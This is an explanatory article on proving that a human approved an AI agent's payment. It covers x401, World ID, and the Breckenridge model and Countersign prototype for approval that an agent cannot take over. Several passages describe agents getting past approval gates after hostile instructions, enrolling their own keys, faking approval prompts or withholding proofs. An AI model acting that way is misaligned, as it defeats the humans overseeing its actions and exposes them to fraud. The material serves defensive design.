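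3. The agent passes the request, unchanged, to Marta's wallet app.
4. The wallet looks for a matching credential. If Marta agrees, it returns a protected answer that includes the challenge.
5. The agent repeats its original call with the answer in a `PROOF-RESPONSE` header.
6. The company checks the answer, the challenge, the credential's issuer and whether the credential is still valid. If a check fails, it can explain why in a `PROOF-RESULT` header.

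The agent can also exchange the answer for a token and use the token on later calls, so Marta doesn't have to open her wallet each time. The token in the draft's example lasts 300 seconds.

#### What the service learns

In the draft's sample request, a bank asks for a financial customer credential and one fact from it, the level of assurance, which must be one of two accepted values. Other services could ask for proof of personhood, country of residence, membership of a professional body or a company's legal standing. x401 can carry an anonymous credential or a full legal name, depending on what the service requests. The draft recommends, but does not require, that services ask for as little as they need.

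The draft also lets a service warn in advance that it will charge a fee. Otherwise someone might hand over personal details before learning of a fee they can't or won't pay.

A request covers a web address, such as the one where the company accepts payments, and has no standard field for an amount or a payee. The company designs its own challenge, so it could include a hash of the payment there. Marta's wallet would still prompt her to share a credential, and she might not realise she was also approving a payment of 4,800 euros. The company could show her the payment on its own web page and open the wallet from there. The draft describes pages like this for AI assistants that can't open a wallet themselves. These pages have the same strengths and weaknesses as URL mode in the Model Context Protocol.

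Proof's *Verified identity for every AI agent* promises that a verified human's delegation is "bound to every action — not just to a session", which goes further than Proof's *x401* draft. In an earlier draft of *x401*, the agent had an identifier that tied it to the exchange, but version 0.2.0 makes this optional. Version 0.2.0 also leaves open how a person could delegate their identity to an agent that works alone, and suggests that Mastercard's Verifiable Intent or something similar might be used for this. Proof's commercial service may well do more than the protocol requires, but a payment company that receives an x401 answer from another provider shouldn't assume that provider does too.

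### When an anonymous human is enough

Suppose the payment company offers every new customer three free transfers, and someone has a thousand agents open accounts and claim the offer. An anonymous credential handles this well because it would link all thousand requests to one person. The company can also renew the offer without learning any names. In an example from IPTF, an Ethereum privacy project, a service limits each person to one session a day by including the date in the context, so the nullifier changes at midnight.

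Suppose the agent pays 4,800 euros into a criminal's account and Marta's company disputes the payment. The payment company has to find out who approved it, whether that person had the authority to do so and what they saw. A proof that some unique human approved the payment would not establish any of this. At most, the payment company could recognise the same nullifier if it appeared again.

| | AgentKit | Human-in-the-loop package | x401 with a credential that names Marta |
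|---|---|---|---|
| When a person took part | At registration | At this approval | When the wallet shared the credential |
| Who it was | No name | No name | The name on the credential |
| Whether they saw the payment | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Whether the proof is tied to this payment | No | Only if the developer puts the payment in the action string | Only if the company puts the payment in the challenge |

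A service can combine the two kinds of evidence. DocuSign, which handles electronic signatures, already uses the identity companies Onfido and Socure to establish who signed a document. According to UC Today's *What If You Weren't Actually There?*, World ID adds evidence that the signer was human. The payment company could likewise link a World ID to Marta's account when she opens it, then get her name from its own records.

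### The case against requiring a legal name

If identity is so useful in a dispute, services might want to demand it from every agent. There are good reasons to resist this.

An agent may visit hundreds of sites in the time a person takes to visit ten. If each site receives Marta's legal name, the sites can combine their records into a detailed account of what she reads, buys and asks about. Proof acknowledges that reusing one credential can make people traceable in this way. Each site would also have to protect the names it collected, and some would fail to do so.

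Automation also removes a useful deterrent to asking for credentials. Few people would upload a passport to read a news article, so few news sites ask for one. If a wallet can answer such a request in a second, a site would lose few readers by asking. Marta may still have to agree each time, but experience with the coding agents' permission prompts suggests that people stop reading requests they see all day.

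Any rule that depends on digitally verifiable identity documents will exclude people who don't have them. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* reports World's claim that over half of the world's population lacks such documents. World benefits from this claim because it sells an alternative.

The alternative has privacy risks of its own. Irises, like faces, can't be changed after a leak. Forrester also notes that a single company, Tools for Humanity, distributes the Orbs, although it aims to share that role eventually. To stay anonymous to the services she uses, Marta has to trust the organisation that enrolled her.

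The case for anonymity is weak for a payment of 4,800 euros, because payment companies generally have to identify their customers anyway. Even so, the payment company here needs to know only that Marta may approve payments for her company, and it doesn't need her passport. Her employer could issue a credential containing a staff number and a limit of 10,000 euros. The payment company would check the limit, and the employer could look up the staff number in a dispute. Proof's *The Identity Infrastructure for the Internet* describes a similar arrangement, in which people prove that they may act for a company without revealing all their personal data. This keeps Marta accountable without giving her legal name to every service the agent uses.

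### Lent and sold credentials

Neither kind of credential shows that the person the issuer checked at enrolment is the one using it now. If Marta lends Jonas her phone and PIN, he can use her World ID as easily as her passkey. Breckenridge and colleagues note that only a biometric check on every approval, such as the face checks in iProov's specification, would prevent this.

She could also lend the credential to the agent itself. The World app is the usual authenticator for a World ID, but an account can have more than one. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that a user could register a second authenticator and give the agent control of it. The agent could then answer its own requests for human approval.

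Strangers might rent out their credentials. If the three free transfers are worth 6 euros and people will lend a World ID for 2, a fraudster makes 4 euros on each account. The requirement still makes fraud harder, because opening a thousand accounts takes a thousand willing people. Proof of personhood therefore raises the cost of running bots, but whether that is enough to deter fraud depends on how much each account is worth.

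The same requirement does not limit false approvals. World's human-in-the-loop package uses a new action string each time, so one borrowed World ID can approve any number of payments.

Anonymity makes lending a credential safer for the lender, because services can't compare nullifiers and don't know whom to pursue. People have more reason to guard a credential that carries their name. If Jonas uses Marta's named credential to approve a fraudulent payment, the payment company will come to her first. This discourages lending, but it also makes theft much worse for the victim.

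How easily someone can pass on a credential depends on what ties it to its holder. The OpenID Foundation (2025) standard that x401 uses for its requests describes several methods. A mobile driving licence contains a portrait, which a service can compare with the person presenting it. Other credentials contain facts such as a name and date of birth, which a service can check, perhaps against another credential. Because these credentials don't need a key stored on a particular device, they work on any device but are also easier to share.

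Thieves can also use a credential without its owner noticing. In a relay attack on x401, a malicious website takes the payment company's request, shows it to a visitor who has a suitable credential, and passes the visitor's answer back as its own. A signed request can prevent this by listing the websites from which a wallet may answer it. This protection doesn't work when the agent sends the request to a remote wallet service, because no website is involved. Anyone who copies one of the reusable tokens may also be able to use it until it expires. A payment company can reduce this risk by tying each token to a key or certificate that the agent controls, which the draft permits but does not require.

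## Inalienable human-in-the-loop: what a proof of approval requires

A payment company that relies on a passkey, a face check or a World ID still has to trust some program between it and Marta. Breckenridge and colleagues worked out how much of that trust a better design can remove. They call human-in-the-loop approval "inalienable" if an agent can't take it over, even when the agent controls the person's computer. In their experiments, agents built on many current models got past existing approval gates after reading hostile instructions.

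### The parties and their channels

The model has three parties and an optional fourth:

- H is the human, here Marta. (The letter no longer stands for a hash function.)
- P is the platform, the computer and software through which she works. The agent controls all of it.
- S is the service, here the payment server. It is honest and carries out exactly the action that she approves.
- T is a trusted entity outside the agent's reach, such as a separate device she carries or a bank branch she visits.

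Messages travel over one-way channels, and each channel has a label that states what an adversary can do to the messages on it.

| Label | Can the adversary read messages? | Can it alter messages or insert its own? |
|---|---|---|
| `ins` (insecure) | Yes | Yes |
| `auth` (authentic) | Yes | No |
| `conf` (confidential) | No | It can insert its own |
| `sec` (secure) | No | No |

ℓ(T→H) is the label of the channel from T to H, and ∅ means there is no such channel. All channels to and from P are insecure, since the agent chooses what P sends. The adversary can also drop or delay messages on any channel, so the model only rules out false approvals and does not guarantee that Marta's approval will arrive.

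A topology is a set of parties and the channels between them. In the plain topology, τ₀, there is no trusted entity, and everything between H and S passes through P. This way of reasoning comes from *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015), which studies online banking and internet voting on compromised computers.

### A definition of approval

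Let m be a message that needs approval, such as "Pay 4,800 euros to Supplier A, invoice 1107". Marta receives it in a request ⟨m, a⟩, where a is any extra data that the protocol needs, such as a code. Her decision is a single bit, bₘ. If bₘ = 1, she sends whatever the protocol prescribes for approving m; otherwise, she sends nothing.

In the model, H.Approved(m) = 1 if the human received a request for m and her decision on it was 1, so she can't approve a message that nobody has shown her.

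An approval protocol has three parts:

- **Enroll** sets up the protocol. At the end, S holds a verification key vk, or the symbol ⊥ if enrolment failed.
- **Approve(m)** asks for approval of m. At the end, S holds a proof π, or ⊥.
- **Verify(vk, m, π)** returns 1 if π is a valid proof for m and 0 if it isn't.

The protocol must have two properties. Completeness means that it works when nobody interferes: if every party follows the protocol and Marta approves m, then Verify(vk, m, π) = 1. Approval-binding means that nobody can fake an approval. Whatever the adversary does, for any message m* and proof π* that it can produce,

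Verify(vk, m*, π*) = 1 implies H.Approved(m*) = 1.

Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a server is complete if it accepts everything and approval-binding if it rejects everything. The adversary is also active during enrolment, so a protocol fails the test if the agent can enrol its own key in Marta's place.

### Why the plain topology can't work

Suppose the payment server can reach Marta only through her computer, and the two have not already set up a shared secret. The agent can do everything the protocol requires of her, such as clicking a button or copying a code from the screen, from within the computer. The server then receives the same messages Marta would have sent.

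The proof makes this precise by comparing two runs for the same payment m.

1. In the honest run, everyone follows the protocol and Marta approves, so bₘ = 1. By completeness, S ends up with vk and π such that Verify(vk, m, π) = 1.
2. In the dishonest run, the agent starts H′, a copy of the human's part of the protocol, inside P. It gives H′ every message meant for Marta, sets the copy's decision to 1, and treats the copy's replies as hers. Marta receives nothing, so H.Approved(m) = 0.

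All of S's channels in τ₀ lead to P. If view(S) is everything that S sends and receives, then

view(S) in the honest run = view(S) in the dishonest run.

S therefore accepts in both runs. In the dishonest run, it accepts a payment that Marta never approved, which breaks approval-binding. So no complete protocol can be approval-binding in the plain topology.

The result holds even if Marta could compute digital signatures in her head, because the agent's copy could do the same with its own key, and the server has no earlier information about which key is hers. But the proof assumes that the agent can imitate whatever the protocol asks of a person, so it doesn't cover puzzles that only humans could solve. The progress of AI models makes such puzzles a poor basis for approving payments.

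#### What a prior secret changes

The assumption that Marta and the server share no secret matters. Basin and colleagues show that if a person and a server share two secret random values, x and y, the person can send x through a compromised computer to communicate y securely. The agent sees x, but it can't tell what x stands for and couldn't have guessed it.

They consider such protocols of little practical interest. Each x works only once, and people would normally read it from a printed sheet of codes, which already counts as a trusted device in their model. An ordinary password is much weaker, because the agent can record it the first time Marta types it and reuse it.

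Even a one-time code must be tied to a particular payment. Suppose the server mails Marta a sheet where 7316 means "yes". The agent could show her a payment of 480 euros, wait for her to type 7316, and submit the code for the payment of 4,800 euros. The sheet can't list a separate code for every invoice, as an election sheet can for every candidate, because there are too many possible invoices.

### The elicitation reply in this model

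Elicitation in the Model Context Protocol fits the plain topology when Marta answers in a client on the agent's computer. The payment server is S, and the client, the agent and the screen are all part of P. The server sends its question to P and receives "accept" from P. An honest client that showed Marta the question and a hostile agent that wrote the reply itself can send identical messages, so the server can't tell them apart by analyzing the reply.

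A field naming the author wouldn't change this, because P would send it too, along with the `requestState` and the access token.

The result also applies to URL mode if Marta opens the page on the same computer, where the agent can click for her. Breckenridge and colleagues make the same point about the protocol's authorisation rules and other proposals for authorising agents, which fall in the plain topology if a person reaches the approval prompt through the agent's platform.

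An "accept" can still be useful evidence, because most agents don't control the whole computer. The researchers call a fully corrupted platform a strong assumption, but they defend it because agents have escaped their restrictions before and people keep giving agents deeper access. A server that accepts a bare "accept" relies on the restrictions on Marta's computer, which it can't inspect. That may be reasonable for a 20-euro order, but a 4,800-euro order calls for better evidence.

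### What a trusted device must be able to do

A device outside the agent's reach is necessary, but it also needs the right channels. According to Theorem 7 of Breckenridge and colleagues, a complete and approval-binding protocol exists if and only if both of these conditions hold:

(i) ℓ(T→H) ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ(H→T) ∈ {auth, sec}

(ii) ℓ(S→T) ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ(T→S) ∈ {auth, sec}

Condition (i) requires that either the device can show Marta something the agent can't read, or she can send the device something the agent can't fake. Otherwise, the agent can read everything the device sends her and answer in her name, much as in the plain topology.

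Condition (ii) is the same requirement between the device and the server. If it fails, the agent can imitate the device in software and get the server to enrol the imitation's key, even though Marta has the real device.

#### One enrolment and one approval

Suppose Marta's device has an authentic channel to the server and she has an authentic channel to the device, so that ℓ(T→S) = auth and ℓ(H→T) = auth. Enrolment takes two steps:

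1. The device creates a private signing key sk and the matching verification key vk, and sends vk to the server over the authentic channel.
2. The server stores vk.

When the invoice arrives, the approval goes like this:

1. The server sends m, "Pay 4,800 euros to Supplier A, invoice 1107", to the platform, which shows Marta the request.
2. If she agrees, she enters m on the device.
3. The device computes π = Sign(sk, m) and sends it to the server through the platform.
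4. The server checks that π is a valid signature on m under vk, and pays.

The agent carries most of these messages but can't gain by interfering with them. If it tries to enrol its own key, the authentic channel stops it. If it shows Marta 480 euros instead of 4,800, she enters 480, and the signature doesn't match the payment the server is waiting to make. If it withholds π, the server pays nothing. The model doesn't cover replay, so the agent could resend an old π. A real server would therefore include a fresh random number in m.

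Another version works even if Marta has to type on the agent's own keyboard, as long as the device has a private screen. The device shows her m with a fresh code c, and she types both into the computer. The device signs only if the pair matches its record. The agent doesn't learn c until she has approved m, and c is valid only for m. If the agent sends her a false request with a code it made up, her answer won't match the device's record. Basin and colleagues had already described a similar protocol, in which a small display shows a message and an authentication code for the user to copy.

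Typing every invoice into a second device would be tedious, so in practice the device displays m and Marta presses a button. A press carries only one bit, "yes", so it counts as an authentic channel for m only if she can trust the display. Otherwise the agent could show her a harmless payment while the device signs a different one.

### Weak and strong guarantees

So far Marta has been cooperative. But she might want the agent to approve invoices overnight, or want to blame it for a payment she regrets. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak guarantee, which holds if the person uses the device as intended, from a strong guarantee, which holds even if the person tries to give the agent the power to approve.

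The strength of the guarantee determines what the payment company can say in a dispute. With a weak guarantee, Marta could have given the agent what it needed to approve payments itself, and the company can't tell the agent's approvals from hers. With a strong one, she can still approve a bad payment, but she can't credibly claim that the agent took over her approval.

The strong version depends on the device's key. Without an attestation, the agent might hold the key, so the channels between server and device count as insecure. The key must also be "encumbered", meaning Marta cannot let the agent act as the device, whether by copying the key or by other means. Many cryptocurrency wallets show their owner a list of words from which another device can rebuild the keys. An honest owner keeps the list private, so such a key can support a weak guarantee if the device attests to it. But an owner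 who wants to delegate can read the words to the agent, so the key is not encumbered.

Settings matter in the same way. If Marta can switch off the fingerprint check required for each approval, a strong guarantee can't rely on that check. If she can mirror the device's screen to her computer, the screen isn't private. But if she would have to relay each request by hand, then under the model she counts as having seen and approved it.

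### Which devices qualify

To apply the theorem to real products, the researchers asked what evidence a server could get about each one's display, input and key.

A display is trusted if the agent can't show Marta a false request that seems to come from the device, and private if the agent can't read it. An input is trusted if software can't operate it. An ordinary phone's touchscreen fails this test because accessibility tools, which phone agents commonly use, can tap and type. Some inputs bypass the operating system. For example, Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes how the iPhone X and later models physically link a button to the Secure Enclave, the hardware that protects a device's keys. In the table, a "keypad" can send any message and a "confirmation" sends only a yes.

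| Device | Display | Input | Key | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a token with a screen | Trusted, private | Trusted confirmation, by PIN | Attested, encumbered | Strong |
| Ledger Nano X wallet | Trusted, private | Trusted confirmation | Attested, encumbered | Strong, with a purpose-built app |
| Ledger Flex or Stax wallet | Trusted, private | Trusted keypad | Attested, encumbered | Strong, with a purpose-built app |
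| Bank's handheld card reader with card | Trusted, private | Trusted keypad | Supplied by the bank; neither attested nor encumbered | Weak |
| Security key without a screen | Untrusted, exposed | Trusted confirmation | Attested, encumbered | Neither |
| Countersign phone app | Trusted, exposed | Trusted confirmation | Attested, encumbered | Strong; on iPhones only if the operating system is intact |
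| World app | Trusted for registered actions, exposed | Untrusted | Attested and encumbered, if the service requires the optional hardware signature | Neither |
| Push-approval app, such as Duo Mobile | Trusted, exposed | Trusted confirmation | Encumbered, not attested | Neither |
| App that generates six-digit codes | Untrusted, exposed | Untrusted | Neither attested nor encumbered | Neither |
| Code by text message or email | Untrusted, exposed | Untrusted | No key | Neither |

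Good key protection isn't enough. The screenless security key meets condition (ii) with hardware as good as a wallet's, but it can't show Marta what it's signing, so the platform chooses which payment her touch approves.

The bank's card reader is much older but does better. Marta types her PIN and the payment details into the reader, which displays a code for her to copy into the computer. The card's key has no attestation, but the bank put it there and delivered the card outside the agent's reach, so the bank knows where the key is. No one else has that assurance. The code also comes from a message authentication code, which the bank could compute with its own copy of the key, so it wouldn't settle a dispute before an outsider. The guarantee is only weak, because Marta could leave the card in a reader connected to her computer and tell the agent the PIN.

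With a push-approval app such as Duo, Marta sees the request on her phone and approves it there. The researchers judged Duo in its strictest configuration, with a fingerprint for every approval and no fallback to text messages or phone calls, and it still failed at enrolment. The app's activation code appears on the platform, so an agent that reads it can enrol a key of its own. If the payment company trusted Duo to check every phone and report honestly, it could have a strong guarantee on Android, but no evidence of its own. In normal use, the text-message and phone-call fallbacks give the agent more ways to get a request approved without Marta.

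Apps that generate six-digit codes fail at enrolment too. The server usually sends the secret as a QR code on the computer screen, and an agent that copies the secret can generate valid codes from then on. The codes also contain no information about the payment.

Little that a company could buy today meets these standards. No app that Ledger has released uses its wallets in the required way, and banks and businesses issue Wultra's Talisman token to their customers and staff. The token displays an action that the service has encoded in a passkey challenge. An ordinary authenticator receives only a hash, so the Talisman presumably gets the readable text some other way.

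### Countersign

Breckenridge and colleagues built a prototype, Countersign, to show that an ordinary phone can give a strong guarantee. It uses the enrolment and approval described above, with a fingerprint or face check instead of typing. The code is open, and its core is about 1,000 lines for the server and 150 for each of the three apps.

#### On Android

At enrolment, Marta's phone creates a signing key in secure hardware. The app sends the public key to the payment server with a chain of certificates that leads back to Google. The certificates record that the key can't leave the hardware, that each use requires a fingerprint or similar check, and which app created the key. The server compares these details with what it expects and checks that the certificates include the fresh challenge it sent.

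The server also has to check that the genuine app is drawing the screen. Countersign uses Google's Play Integrity service, which signs a verdict on whether the phone is a certified model with an unmodified system and recent security updates, and whether the app matches the version in Google's store. Countersign requests a new verdict for every approval.

When the invoice arrives, the app displays the payment. It blocks other apps from drawing over its window and checks that nothing covers it. Marta scans her fingerprint, and the secure hardware signs the exact text the app displayed. The sensor sends its reading straight to that hardware, so software can't fake the touch.

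The hardware detects that the fingerprint matched, but not what was on the screen at that moment. The link between the two depends entirely on the integrity of the app and the operating system.

#### On iPhones and Ledger wallets

The iPhone version relies more on trust. Apple's attestation service confirms that a request comes from the genuine app on a genuine device, but it doesn't show whether the device has been jailbroken, meaning that someone has removed the system's built-in restrictions. The keys that Apple attests also can't require a face or fingerprint check. Countersign works around this by using an attested key to authenticate a second key that does require the check. But the server can't verify that requirement and has to rely on what the app reports. If the operating system has been altered, the guarantee fails, and the server may not detect it.

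The Ledger version relies on less software. The wallet has its own screen and buttons, and the agent can't run code on it. Marta reads the payment there and approves it by pressing both buttons or, on newer models, holding her finger on the screen. According to Ledger, apps can't read the attestation keys and can only ask the wallet's operating system to sign with them. The signature depends on a hash of the running app. If someone installed an imitation of Countersign that signed without asking her, its hash would differ and the payment server could reject the signature.

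#### What the researchers tested

They ran all three versions from start to finish on real devices: a Pixel 7, an iPhone 16 Pro Max and a Ledger Flex. In each case the server checked the manufacturer's actual certificates. This shows that today's hardware can supply the evidence the theorem requires. They didn't study whether people read the screen, which they treat as a separate problem. They argue that if Countersign replaced emailed codes, a misled agent could only make a request appear on the user's device. That follows from the proof if the assumptions about the device hold.

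### A screen beyond the operating system's control

Phones once had a better way to address the weak link between the fingerprint and the screen. Android Protected Confirmation, introduced with Android 9, moved the approval prompt into the trusted execution environment, a protected part of the phone that runs separately from the operating system. According to Android's *Protected Confirmation*, the prompt is meant to be reliable even if an attacker has taken over Android and its kernel, the core of the system.

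Android's guide for developers sets out the procedure, which for Marta's payment would be:

1. The app creates a key that works only after a trusted confirmation. The payment server checks the key's attestation and stores its public half.
2. For each payment, the server supplies a fresh random number.
3. The protected environment displays "Pay 4,800 euros to Supplier A?" and waits for Marta to confirm.
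4. It returns the text that she saw, together with the random number, and the app signs both with the key.
5. The server verifies the signature, the random number and the text before it pays.

Marta has confirmed only the text of the prompt. If it said "Confirm your payment" and the amount was in the accompanying data, the signature would cover the 4,800 euros but wouldn't show that she had seen the amount. According to Android's *ConfirmationPrompt* documentation, servers should generate the expected sentence themselves and compare it with the signed one.

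Android's *Protected confirmation implementation* lists what phone makers must do to make the display trustworthy. The prompt must ignore all input for at least one second, so that a person who is already tapping doesn't approve it by accident. It must show the full text, or cancel if the text doesn't fit. Other apps can't put notifications on top of it, and screen-sharing software can't display it or answer it. The prompt doesn't rotate, because a compromised system could use rotation to mislead people about which button is which. If the phone uses a physical button, the kernel must not control any component that can send a signal down the button's wire.

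Android's engineers said they deprecated Android Protected Confirmation because few developers used it and each manufacturer had to maintain its own display code inside the protected environment. They pointed developers to keys that require a fingerprint or PIN, which they described as less secure but more widespread. The feature's present status is a little unclear. In *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, Bires removed the deprecation warnings from one part of the code, describing them as an "inadvertent partial deprecation", and Android's reference page of February 2026 still lists the feature without a warning. Developers can't count on a given phone supporting it.

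Agents may create more demand for this confirmation screen than ordinary banking apps did. They also make one of its limits a bigger problem, because the screen may be unavailable while accessibility services are running, and phone agents often work through those services. An app that then fell back to an ordinary dialog would lose the protection just when an agent was active. Breckenridge and colleagues urge phone makers to offer such a screen again and to let apps prove that a key requires a fingerprint.

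### What a valid proof leaves open

#### The manufacturer

Every attestation relies on a company's certification. On phones, Google or Apple certifies the device, and their servers have to be available when the app requests an attestation. Every Ledger wallet gets its certificate from Ledger in the factory. If a manufacturer were dishonest, or a thief obtained its certifying key, software could pass for a genuine device, and the payment server would accept its proofs. The theorem moves trust from the software on Marta's computer to a company that the agent is much less likely to control.

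An attestation also describes a device at one moment. If an attacker breaks into an iPhone after enrolment, the old attestation remains valid. Android's fresh verdicts reduce this problem but don't eliminate it, because the phone measures its system only when it starts. A server that requires certified devices also excludes people who have installed a different operating system on their phones.

#### Lost devices

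Countersign has no backup for its signing key, because if Marta could restore the key elsewhere, she could also give it to the agent. If she loses her phone, she has to enrol a new one.

The proof covers enrolment only in a world with one human and one device. With more people and devices, the payment server also has to connect a new device to the right account, which the researchers treat as a setup assumption. They suggest enrolling from a session that Marta opened before the agent controlled her computer, or having the device send the service biometric information. Using an earlier session works well for a first enrolment but badly for a replacement device, because by then the agent may have been on the computer for months. If a company replaced lost devices after an emailed code, an attacker with a genuine phone could enrol it in Marta's place. Requiring a visit to a branch or a check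 by her employer would be safer.

#### Someone else's hands

A strong guarantee stops Marta from delegating to software, but not from giving the device and its PIN to Jonas. If Jonas approves the payment, the definition is still satisfied, because a human approved it. As with a World ID, preventing this would take a biometric check of Marta at every approval.

The model assumes that agents can't physically operate devices. A determined user could build a machine to press the button, but that takes effort, and the user would find it hard to claim afterwards that the agent had pressed it without their knowledge.

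#### The order of approvals

Each proof concerns one message, and the agent can still choose which proofs to deliver. Suppose Marta approves a payment to Supplier B, notices a mistake and approves its cancellation. The agent could deliver the first proof and withhold the second, so that the payment goes through even though both approvals are genuine. The payment company would have to handle this in its own rules, for example by waiting an hour before it pays or by letting her cancel by phone.

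The service also has to do the checking, so the approach doesn't automatically protect files on Marta's own computer. Someone would have to put those files behind a separate service that the agent can't reach. Companies that run AI models on their own infrastructure face the same problem on a larger scale, because an agent there might be able to approve its own actions.

#### Approval without reading

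Under the definition, Marta has approved m if she received the request and her decision was 1. She need not have read the payment, understood it or compared it with the invoice, so a person who approves every prompt out of habit would still produce valid proofs. The researchers deliberately exclude these matters, along with the wording and layout of requests, and they say that Countersign's proofs are not evidence of due attention.
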